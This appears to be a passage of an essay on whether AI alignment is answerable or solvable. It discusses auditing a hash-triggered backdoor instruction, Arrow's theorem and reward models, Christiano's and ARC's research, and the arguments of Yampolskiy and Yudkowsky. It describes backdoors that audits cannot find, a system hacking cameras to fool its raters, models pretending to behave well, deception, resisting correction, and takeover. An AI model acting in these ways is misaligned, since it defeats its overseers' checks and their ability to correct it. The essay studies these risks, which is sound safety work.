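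Cryptography provides a stronger case because it raises a hard question about a single system. A secure hash function turns a 256-bit code into another 256-bit string that looks random. The hash is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Suppose the assistant's program contains an instruction to empty the shop's account if a request includes a code whose hash is a certain value v. An auditor can read the instruction and still not know whether anybody has a code that would trigger it.

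Suppose an assistant's program contains an instruction to empty an account if a request includes a code that produces the value v. If someone chose v at random, there is about a 37 percent chance that no such code exists, and if one does, nobody is ever likely to find it. If someone calculated v from a secret code, that person can empty the account. The instruction looks the same in both cases, and trying every code would take about 10^77 attempts, so even an auditor with complete access to the program could not tell whether the assistant is safe on every request.

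This limit depends on the assumption that nobody can reverse the hash function quickly, and such assumptions can fail, as some did in October 2026. The auditor can also delete the instruction, which protects the shop from it but leaves the question about the original program open. Deleting a similar condition from a large neural network is much harder, because it might be spread over millions of weights and might go unnoticed.

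Access to an AI system also does not reveal what will happen in the world around it. Großmann imagines a system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to another molecule. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on nearly the same kind of binding. An auditor who had read every weight of the system could not have known this, because the missing fact was about biology. Waiting may be enough to resolve this kind of uncertainty, however, since more of the untested conditions occur the longer a system is in use.

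If the question covers an unlimited range of conditions, one failure would answer it with a no, but no number of successes would answer it with a yes. A narrower question, such as whether the assistant would have paid one particular refund request in Icelandic, is easy to answer for anyone who has a copy of the assistant, because they can send it the request and see what it does. But if the shop deletes every copy before anybody has tried this, and keeps no record from which the assistant could be rebuilt, the question will almost certainly stay open forever. Whoever deleted the last copy would have good reason to believe this, as the executor does about the letter he burned.

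## Conceptual alignment questions, which have no agreed test for an answer

People disagree about what would count as an answer when a shop owner asks whether her assistant had goals, or whether it was aligned with her customers as a group when they wanted different things from it. They could go on disagreeing even if they had a working copy of the assistant. By contrast, if the shop has deleted every copy, it may never learn how the assistant would have handled one particular refund request, but everyone knows what would have answered that question.

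Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer, no method for resolving it is widely accepted, and people can still make progress by debating arguments. Many topics mix conceptual questions with other kinds. For example, which conditions a voting rule should meet is a conceptual question, but whether a given set of conditions can all be met at once is a mathematical one.

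### What people will accept as an answer

Kügler observes that most questions people call unanswerable already have answers, which those people reject as inadequate. Anyone who calls such a question unanswerable therefore assumes a standard for what counts as an adequate answer.

Kügler looks for this standard in the logic of questions. The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel define a direct answer as one that answers a question completely and adds nothing more. If someone asks who wrote the song "Desolation Row", "Bob Dylan" and "Neil Young" are both direct answers, although the second is false. "Neil Young or Bob Dylan" is not a direct answer, because it is incomplete. But the form of an answer does not determine whether it is complete. "The world exists because God created it" has the same form as "The world exists because Michelangelo painted it", and a believer may find the first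 complete and the second absurd. Belnap and Steel ultimately explain a direct answer as the kind of response the questioner wants. Kügler adds that people learn from others which answers to accept, for example at university.

If that is right, nobody can tell from a conceptual question's wording whether it is answerable, because the wording doesn't specify what would count as an answer. Suppose a lawyer, an economist and a moral philosopher all ask how to align an assistant with a million users who disagree. The lawyer would accept a policy that obeys the law wherever the users live. The economist would want a rule that combines the users' preferences and meets stated fairness conditions. The philosopher would want to know what the assistant ought to do even if most of the users are mistaken. Any of them might reject the answers that satisfy the other two and conclude that the question has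 no answer.

Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, comes close to the economist's view when he describes alignment as finding fair principles for taking account of the different values people actually hold. The philosopher could accept every theorem about such principles and still think nobody had answered her question.

Whether an AI model has goals is a similar question. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about what language models can do to deep philosophical disagreements about language and cognition. Suppose an assistant keeps finding ways around obstacles until it finishes a task. Some people say a system has a goal if treating it as having one reliably predicts what it does, so they would say this assistant has one. Others require an internal state that represents the finished task and steers the assistant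 toward it, so they would want to look inside the model. Still others think nothing has goals unless it feels a desire. All of them could agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether the assistant has goals.

### Is alignment solvable in principle?

Alignment researchers often claim that alignment is solvable in principle, usually in one confident sentence. They sometimes add a loose analogy, such as that humans are intelligent and manage to align with other humans, or that engineers have solved other problems that looked impossible.

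People who say alignment is solvable define "solvable" differently. Some mean only that a suitable program exists mathematically, even if no one could ever find it. Others add that a physical computer must be able to run it. A still weaker definition requires only that a world in which people solve alignment is logically possible, even if past events have already ruled this out for us. Almost anything that involves no contradiction is solvable in that sense, so the claim is little help to someone deciding whether to work on the problem, who needs to know whether people can reach a solution from where they are now.

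They also disagree about what "alignment" means. One minimal definition requires only enough control over an AI system to keep the chance that it causes human extinction below some guaranteed level. Disagreement among users hardly matters under this definition, since nearly all of them want humanity to survive. Under Halpern's definition, their disagreement is the main problem. A proof that alignment is impossible in Halpern's sense could therefore leave it possible in the minimal sense, and people who had not agreed on a definition would disagree about what the proof showed. Hilbert's tenth problem also had to wait for a definition, in its case of "algorithm", but mathematicians soon accepted one.

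### Whether these are genuine questions

By Schlick's test, the shop owner's question about goals is genuine only if she can describe some finding about the assistant that would bear on it. Schlick applied the test generously, counting whether there is life after death as a genuine question because dying is one way to find out. Ludwig Wittgenstein held a similar view early on. He wrote in the *Tractatus* (1921) that all true propositions together make up the whole of natural science, and that any question that can be asked can also be answered.

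Schlick's principle seems to fail its own test. No observation appears to bear on whether a question must come with a method for answering it, and a person can deny that it must without contradicting herself. Schlick wrote that his article had no room for a real proof. Wittgenstein accepted the parallel consequence for his own book and called its sentences nonsense that the reader should discard after understanding them. A defender can treat the principle as a recommendation about how to use the word "meaning", but then people who find their question clear have no strong reason to follow it. Kügler notes that such a restrictive criterion can look like an arbitrary premise to anyone outside the tradition that adopted it.

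Even after dismissing a question, people still have to make the decision that depends on it. *Logical Positivism*, a collection of readings, describes the view that moral statements only express feelings and try to produce similar feelings in others. If that view is right, the question of which way of combining users' preferences is fair has no true answer. But developers still have to pick one, and they will want to hear arguments first.

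Many philosophers expect analysis to replace a vague question with clearer ones. Bertrand Russell, whom Kügler quotes, thought that every advance in knowledge takes some problems away from philosophy. Researchers might replace the question of whether the assistant has goals with two that experiments can answer: whether it looks for a new route when someone blocks the old one, and whether altering one part of its internal activity changes the outcome it works toward.

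A critic will suspect that these questions change the subject. Cooper and colleagues count whether a formal definition faithfully captures an intuitive concept as a conceptual question, so analysis always leaves at least one such question to answer. Sometimes people can answer it fairly well. In the 1930s, Turing and others proposed definitions of a procedure that looked very different, and mathematicians then proved that they all cover exactly the same functions, which was good evidence that the definitions had captured what people meant. The proposed definitions of a goal do not agree like this. A thermostat has a goal if a goal is whatever predicts behavior, but not if goals require a feeling of desire.

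The British philosopher Colin McGinn holds that some genuine questions lie beyond human concepts. As Marzęda (2021) explains in *Are There Unanswerable Questions?*, McGinn calls a question a *problem* if it is within a creature's cognitive limits and a *mystery* if its answer lies outside them. A mystery is just as natural a question about something just as real, and a mystery for one species may be an ordinary problem for another. McGinn names several mysteries for humans, including consciousness, the self and free will.

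His evolutionary argument is that humans cannot fly unaided because they lack the equipment, so their minds must have gaps too. This makes it likely that some questions are beyond us but, as Marzęda objects, does not show that consciousness is one of them. Marzęda also asks which two whole numbers no human will ever add together. Such pairs must exist, since people will do only finitely many sums, but anyone told of a particular pair can add the two numbers at once.

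McGinn argues more specifically that we know our own consciousness by direct acquaintance and can hardly turn this knowledge into the concepts a theory needs. He also assumes that the mind is made up of specialized modules, none of which suits the task. Marzęda finds these assumptions far from obvious, and points out that people today solve problems that medieval people could not, although we have not evolved into a different kind of creature. Kügler adds that McGinn expects any true explanation to combine simple elements according to laws. McGinn's argument, like du Bois-Reymond's, therefore depends on a premise about what explanations must look like, which a critic can reject.

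Marzęda also doubts that what McGinn calls a mystery is a single question. Some philosophers ask whether strict laws connect mental events with physical ones, and others ask whether the mind can be explained without using mental terms. Answering one question would not necessarily answer the other. McGinn's arguments therefore give good reason to believe that human mysteries exist, but not that the candidates he names are among them.

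### What Arrow's theorem settles

Conceptual questions can become mathematical if people define their terms. The best-known example is how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* gives the standard illustration, in which three voters rank three options. The same pattern can arise when users ask an assistant about a risky dose of medicine, and the assistant can refuse, answer with a warning, or answer plainly.

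| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | refuse | warn | answer plainly |
| Ben | warn | answer plainly | refuse |
| Cleo | answer plainly | refuse | warn |

Cleo would rather get no answer than a lecture. The group prefers refusing to warning, warning to answering plainly, and answering plainly to refusing, each by two to one. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them.

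Perhaps some cleverer rule than majority voting would help. Suppose we want a rule for three people and three options that meets these conditions:

- Whatever rankings the three people have, the rule turns them into a group ranking, which may contain ties but no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
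- The rule treats all people alike and all options alike.

No such rule exists, and the proof is short:

1. By the last two conditions, every two-to-one split must have the same kind of result. Either the majority always wins, or the minority always wins, or the two options always tie.
2. If the majority always wins, the rankings in the table produce a circle. If the minority always wins, they produce the same circle in reverse. So the two options must always tie.
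3. Now suppose that Ann ranks the options refuse, warn, plain, that Ben ranks them refuse, plain, warn, and that Cleo ranks them warn, refuse, plain.
4. They split two to one over refusing and warning, so these tie. They also split two to one over warning and answering plainly, so these tie too. In a ranking, refusing and answering plainly must then tie as well.
5. But all three people prefer refusing to answering plainly, so the group must too. This is a contradiction.

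In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a much stronger theorem. He replaced the last condition with the requirement that there be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, no procedure meets the conditions except in the very simplest cases.

This is an impossibility proof like the one about trisecting an angle, and nobody could have found it until "combine everyone's preferences fairly" had a precise definition. But it settles the question only for people who accept every condition. Anyone else can keep looking for a fair rule and debate which condition to give up.

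One response is to stop requiring the rule to handle every set of rankings. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting works if the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favorite. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that preferences like those in the table do not fit any such line. The last column shows that each option is somebody's worst, but the option in the middle of a line cannot be anyone's worst. Whether real users' preferences fit a line is an empirical question.

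Another option is to weaken the condition about pairs. The Borda count gives an option two points for each person who ranks it first and one for each person who ranks it second. In the table, all three options tie with three points. If Cleo starts to prefer refusing to answering plainly, refusing rises to four points and beats warning, although nobody has changed how they rank refusing against warning. Arrow's condition forbids this. But Cleo now ranks answering plainly between refusing and warning, which may mean she prefers refusing to warning more strongly than before. If a rule may take account of this, but must also meet some further conditions about majority rule and consistency, only the Borda count qualifies. Someone who cares more about keeping third options from affecting the result can still reject it.

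The same choices arise when developers train language models. They often train a reward model on people's judgments and use it to score possible answers. Scores always produce a ranking, so a reward model trained on the preferences of Ann, Ben and Cleo would have to depart from the majority on at least one pair. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) relates such training methods to voting rules, including maximal lotteries. Here a maximal lottery would pick each of the three options with equal probability, which avoids the circle by not ranking them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) studies what it takes to make a reward model consistent with unanimous and majority preferences. The method gives each answer some slack and finds the smallest amount that lets the model meet these conditions. Developers can learn from such work how hard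 a condition is to meet, but not whether it is the right one to impose on Cleo.

### How researchers judge conceptual work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people check it. In the easiest cases, they see whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments and mathematics. He calls research conceptual when people can't check it in either of these ways by the time they need to judge it, and have to rely on thinking and arguing instead. A forecast of the next 20 years is conceptual in this sense, although it will eventually turn out right or wrong. Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

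In *can we safely automate alignment research*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that conceptual progress matters more in normal science than Carlsmith allows. That may well be true, but Carlsmith classifies results by how people check them, not by the kind of thinking that produced them.

Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy are widespread and long-lasting. But philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. Some conceptual work also becomes testable later. Researchers could once only discuss in theory whether an AI system might deceive its developers about its aims, but they can now test parts of that question on real models.

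Until such tests are possible, alignment researchers sometimes borrow ways of arguing from computer science. One example starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure of what people want becomes unreliable once someone optimizes hard for it. A school that cares only about exam results may stop teaching anything the exam leaves out. The law seems to assume that people want something fixed, but their wishes change. One reply is that changing wishes are at least as hard to satisfy as fixed ones, so the problem remains. This argument has the form of a reduction, but nobody has proved the comparison, and it could be false. If people come to like whatever an AI system gives them, changing wishes may be easier to satisfy. Putting the argument in this form still helps critics see which step to attack.

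Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are more pessimistic. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but they think alignment research involves many on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, researchers cannot safely put a dangerous system in charge of something important to see what happens, so they have to judge how much a test of its honesty reveals about how it would behave in that role. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

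AI systems that do research could make answers to these questions harder to judge. If developers train them to win the approval of human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that some AI-written solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. If McGinn is right that some problems are beyond human understanding, an AI system might one day solve one, and people would have trouble telling its solution from a persuasive mistake.

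Cooper and colleagues suggest judging individual arguments, which they think is easier than judging conclusions. One example in their dataset is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critic objects that the second premise is the moral one, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. The same raters gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1. People can agree with these ratings without having settled whether facts alone can ever establish a duty.

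In a larger test, four to six people rated each of 52 objections, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one objection despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. This is encouraging, but the raters were a handful of people with similar interests, including several of the dataset's creators. According to Kügler, people learn from their colleagues what counts as a good answer, so some of this agreement may reflect a shared education.

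Researchers now use the same approach to measure AI systems. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that the best model they had tested by August 2026 scored 73.6, where 0 means random guessing. They put the highest achievable score at about 91 rather than 100, mainly because human ratings are noisy. Most of the index measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of the human raters, so a model would lose points for noticing a flaw that all of them had missed. Another part checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A, which requires no human verdict on the answers. This part detects only inconsistency, which is always a mistake, so a model can pass and still be wrong.

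## Whether an unsolvable alignment problem would show itself

People who work on an open question for some years might find out why it has no solution, even if nothing in the question itself shows that it is unsolvable. Paul Christiano thinks that if a central part of the alignment problem is unsolvable, there is a good chance such work would reveal why. Christiano co-wrote the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

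### Christiano's argument

In AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he would expect many algorithm problems made up at random to be impossible. He expected people to solve many of the possible ones within a year, and many of the rest within 10 or 100 years. He thought a problem would rarely need a huge effort without being provably impossible. He therefore saw a reasonable chance that alignment would be fairly easy, and at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve AI safety on paper in advance.

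Christiano set a more definite target in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of how it produces such a system. The method also had to be competitive, meaning that developers would lose little performance by using it. He put the chance of finding one at 25 to 50 percent.

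Christiano searched for an alignment method by proposing one and then looking for a plausible story in which it fails. Suppose developers train a system to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses the plan with the best rating. If the system understands the world better than the raters do, it might find a plan that hacks the cameras to show something more pleasing than any real outcome. Christiano did not know whether this would happen in practice, but he rejected the method because the story was plausible.

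His reasons for expecting to learn something even from failure come to roughly this:

1. Worst-case alignment, in which a method has to work however the facts about neural networks turn out, resembles a problem in mathematics or theoretical computer science.
2. Researchers surprisingly often either solve such problems or develop a clear picture of why they can't.
3. So if no method works in the worst case, there is a good chance that they will find a "hard case", a simple situation in which they can say what causes misalignment and do not know how to prevent it.

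Christiano counted a general explanation of why alignment is impossible as a second way for his research to succeed. He was also somewhat encouraged that he had not yet seen a good reason to think it impossible.

How encouraging that is depends on premise 2. Suppose someone starts with a one-in-three chance that a worst-case method exists. If one exists, they think ten years of work would have a 50 percent chance of finding it. If none exists, they think the same work would have an 80 percent chance of explaining why. Ten years with neither result would raise the chance that a method exists from 33 to 56 percent. But if the chance of finding the explanation were only 20 percent, the same ten years would lower the chance that a method exists to 24 percent.

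### Doubts about the premises

Christiano raised several of the objections himself. The main one is that the problem is stated very imprecisely, because he could not define a "plausible story" or list the facts about the world that a method may rely on. Nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world the way a theorist can specify every point and line of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. He replied that cryptographers also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and gradually arrived at exact definitions. Cryptography shows that vague problems can become precise, but it is weak evidence about how often they do, because people remember it because it succeeded.

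Christiano also said in the 2019 interview that the messier a problem is, the less likely it is to be impossible and the more likely it is to need a great deal of work. His example of a problem that has taken a very long time was factoring, where people keep finding slightly better methods. He described the real alignment problem as a messy practical one and compared only its worst-case version to a theory problem. People could therefore fail to solve the practical problem for a long time even though no theorem explains the failure.

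Premise 2 rests on Christiano's impression of the field, and nobody has a random sample of theory problems to check it against. He noted in the 2021 essay that academics typically pick problems they think they can solve, which would make the success rate look higher than it is. He also allowed that worst-case alignment might be as hard as P versus NP, but thought researchers would then at least get partial explanations like the barrier results.

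The 3SUM hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, even though 3SUM is a very clean problem and theorists had what looked like a good account of why nobody had found a substantially faster method. A hard case for alignment would have much the same standing as that account, because it would describe where known methods fail without proving that every method must fail.

Christiano had to repair a hard case in his own work. One of his proposals was to search only for models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. In the hard case for this proposal, an AI system simulates the world atom by atom and reads its camera data off the simulation. Concepts that people understand would not improve its predictions, so training would not lead the system to learn them. Christiano noticed that this case was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a complete simulation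 of a world that contains it. But the same difficulty arose when he replaced the atoms with a simpler model that was still alien to people.

### What ARC has found since

ARC's later work is more precise. Suppose developers have a program that recognizes catastrophic outputs and want to know how often a model would produce one. They could run the model on random inputs, but this takes far too long if catastrophes are rare. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18, and measuring it directly would take about 10^18 random tests. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million tests in all, and multiply the results.

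ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every neural network. According to its matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. The estimate cannot rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones, an assumption that fails when a shop's first Icelandic customers write in. ARC also requires the same explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. Otherwise the principle would be trivial, because the explanation could simply contain the answer.

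The researchers have had most success with random objects. In 2025 they could estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1. This is consistent with the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computing every permanent exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method for wide networks with random weights that beats sampling in theory and in experiments.

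Trained networks are much harder. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described tests on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat simple random sampling but did worse than sophisticated methods that used only outputs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, also of ARC, wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single nontrivial case of finding the structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He said that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

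Winer also described something close to the hard case that Christiano had predicted. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time could learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If someone could scramble a network's weights in this way, no analysis of the finished network would work in the worst case, though this limit depends on the cryptographers' unproved belief. ARC's response is to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. This changes the permitted means, much as marking the ruler does for someone who wants to trisect an angle.

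David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025, very skeptical of its plans. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes one problem, which is that an explanation has to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text. "This model behaves well whenever we ask it to" might then also be taken as given, and the explanation would miss a model that is only pretending. In a 2026 comment on the post, an ARC researcher replied that explanations now have to account for everything a network computes, and can take as given only facts about the data it receives. The researcher added that simple facts are preferable, and that "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The comment described the new claims as bolder and easier to refute.

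Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Conway's sequence starting from 8 need not be a counterexample, because ARC would accept a probabilistic argument where Conway wanted a proof. The second bet is that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network. He gives this less than even odds. He said in the comments that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest of its test networks, some of which are tiny.

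He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The 2021 estimate of 25 to 50 percent had no deadline and covered any method, so the two figures are not directly comparable. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Such a failure would count against one approach, but to support premise 3, the researchers would also have to explain why no other approach could do better.

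### Ellen, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky

Remmelt Ellen, who organizes research programs in AI safety, objects that researchers in the field have assumed from the start that the alignment problem can be solved. Inventors of perpetual motion machines made the same assumption about their problem, and more effort did not help them. Ellen proposes defining "control", "general AI" and "stay safe" exactly, then trying to derive a contradiction. Funders had already spent tens of millions of dollars looking for a solution when he suggested spending a few million looking for a proof that there is none.

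This is a reasonable hedge, and it fits Christiano's view that an explanation of impossibility would be a success. Ellen's own case for impossibility is weaker. He argues that a self-sufficient AI system could detect and correct only a tiny part of its effects on the world, and that its hardware tolerates temperatures and pressures that would kill people. Over time, he thinks, the parts that persist will be those that change their surroundings to suit machines, until humans can no longer survive. But he admits that all control is incomplete and that what matters is whether people can achieve enough of it. The limits he lists do not show that they can't, because incomplete control can be enough, as when a thermostat keeps a house warm by responding only to temperature.

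Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that full control of advanced AI is impossible. One of his arguments uses the order "Disobey!". A system that obeys this order has disobeyed, and a system that disobeys it has obeyed, so no system can follow every order. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that a system will fail to follow the orders people want to give. Similarly, no one can correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?" with a yes or a no, but people can still be useful witnesses.

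Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. He says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into it. They sometimes do, but often they can only show that a problem is solvable by solving it. For example, nobody knew in 2001 whether a polynomial-time test for primes existed, and three people later proved that one did by finding it.

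Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, is far more pessimistic than Christiano about the outcome, but he explicitly does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries that the first serious mistake with a sufficiently capable system would kill everyone, whereas scientists usually need many failed attempts before they succeed. He also thinks people have little time, because more and more organizations will be able to build such a system.

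If Yudkowsky is right, Christiano's argument offers little reassurance, because people could run out of time on a solvable problem, where there would be no impossibility to discover. Christiano partly agrees. He expects that in most possible futures existing methods could in principle work all the way up to broadly superhuman AI, but that developers might still apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover.

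In 2006 Yudkowsky described what an impossibility proof might have to show, for example that no AI system can rewrite itself many times while keeping its total chance of going wrong low. With a constant 0.1 percent chance of failure at each rewrite, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 rewrites is 63 percent. But if the risk starts at 0.1 percent and halves each time, the total stays below 0.2 percent however many rewrites there are. So such a proof would have to show that the risk per rewrite cannot shrink quickly enough.

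### What an impossibility proof could do

During the Second World War, American physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and calculated that it would not. In an online debate, one participant asked what would have happened if they had found the opposite. He proposed looking for a similar result about AI, a proof that nobody can guarantee alignment as systems become more intelligent, and hoped it would persuade governments to act.

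Another participant expected such a proof to resemble Turing's theorem about the halting problem. The best reply was that people can still write programs that provably halt, despite Turing's theorem. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 is one, and most useful software is simple enough to allow this kind of proof. Developers need one aligned system rather than a test that works on every system. To rule that out, a theorem would have to establish the much stronger claim that nobody can prove even one capable system aligned. Nobody in the debate knew of a comparable result about other programs.

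Even that would leave open whether people could be 99.9 percent sure that a system is aligned, and many developers would accept those odds. Others expected a company to say that the proof's assumptions did not apply to its product. The dispute over von Neumann's proof shows that such a reply can be correct. One participant noted that alignment might also be impossible because people want contradictory things. But they would not get what they want without AI either, so this kind of impossibility is no reason to stop building AI.

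A narrower result would be easier to obtain and might change more decisions. In an older exchange, Christiano proposed examining one research program at a time, such as a particular way of training neural networks, to find either a way to align the systems it produces with little overhead or an argument that no such way exists. A critic replied that such an argument would not show that aligned AI can't compete, because people would assume that somebody could build an equally capable aligned system another way. Christiano thought the argument would still be useful, since developers might switch to another approach or agree that the dangerous one needed other precautions.

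How much a result should change people's plans depends on what it rules out. Christiano said in 2019 that he would not be very alarmed to learn that no method can align arbitrarily intelligent systems, because some method might still work nearly all the time. Learning that nothing like current techniques could work at all would be much worse. He added that a clear demonstration would itself reduce the danger, since hardly anyone wants to build a system they know will turn against them.

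### Decisions that can be made without knowing

If nobody yet knows how to align a dangerous system, the decision to switch it on does not depend on whether alignment is possible. A participant in the online debate compared switching it on to starting a chain reaction that will burn the atmosphere unless someone contains it. Whether a container is possible makes no difference until somebody has built one. The comparison will persuade only people who already think that an unaligned system would probably be catastrophic. Christiano thought in 2019 that failing to align AI would make the future about 10 percent worse on average, partly because people might cope with the problems as they arose.

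Safeguards that don't depend on solving the alignment problem are also worth having. For example, a bank's payment limit protects a shop even if no one can ever verify the aims of the shop's AI assistant.

Research can be worth funding even if the odds that the problem is solvable are fairly low. Christiano guessed in 2019 that a thorough effort might cut the 10 percent loss to 5 percent, and that one additional researcher might contribute a thousandth of that reduction, or one part in 20,000 of the value of the future. Someone who thinks the problem is half as likely to be solvable would halve this to one part in 40,000, which is still a great deal for one career. The estimate is rough, but a small change in the odds of solvability would not reverse the conclusion. It would matter more in choosing between this research and other ways of reducing the same risk.

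Whether alignment is solvable matters most for decisions about how long to wait. A government that bans advanced AI "until alignment is solved" cannot know in advance whether the ban will be temporary or permanent, because that depends on whether a solution exists. Christiano thinks a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Lawmakers could instead set a fixed period and decide beforehand what they will do if it ends with neither a solution nor a proof that none exists.
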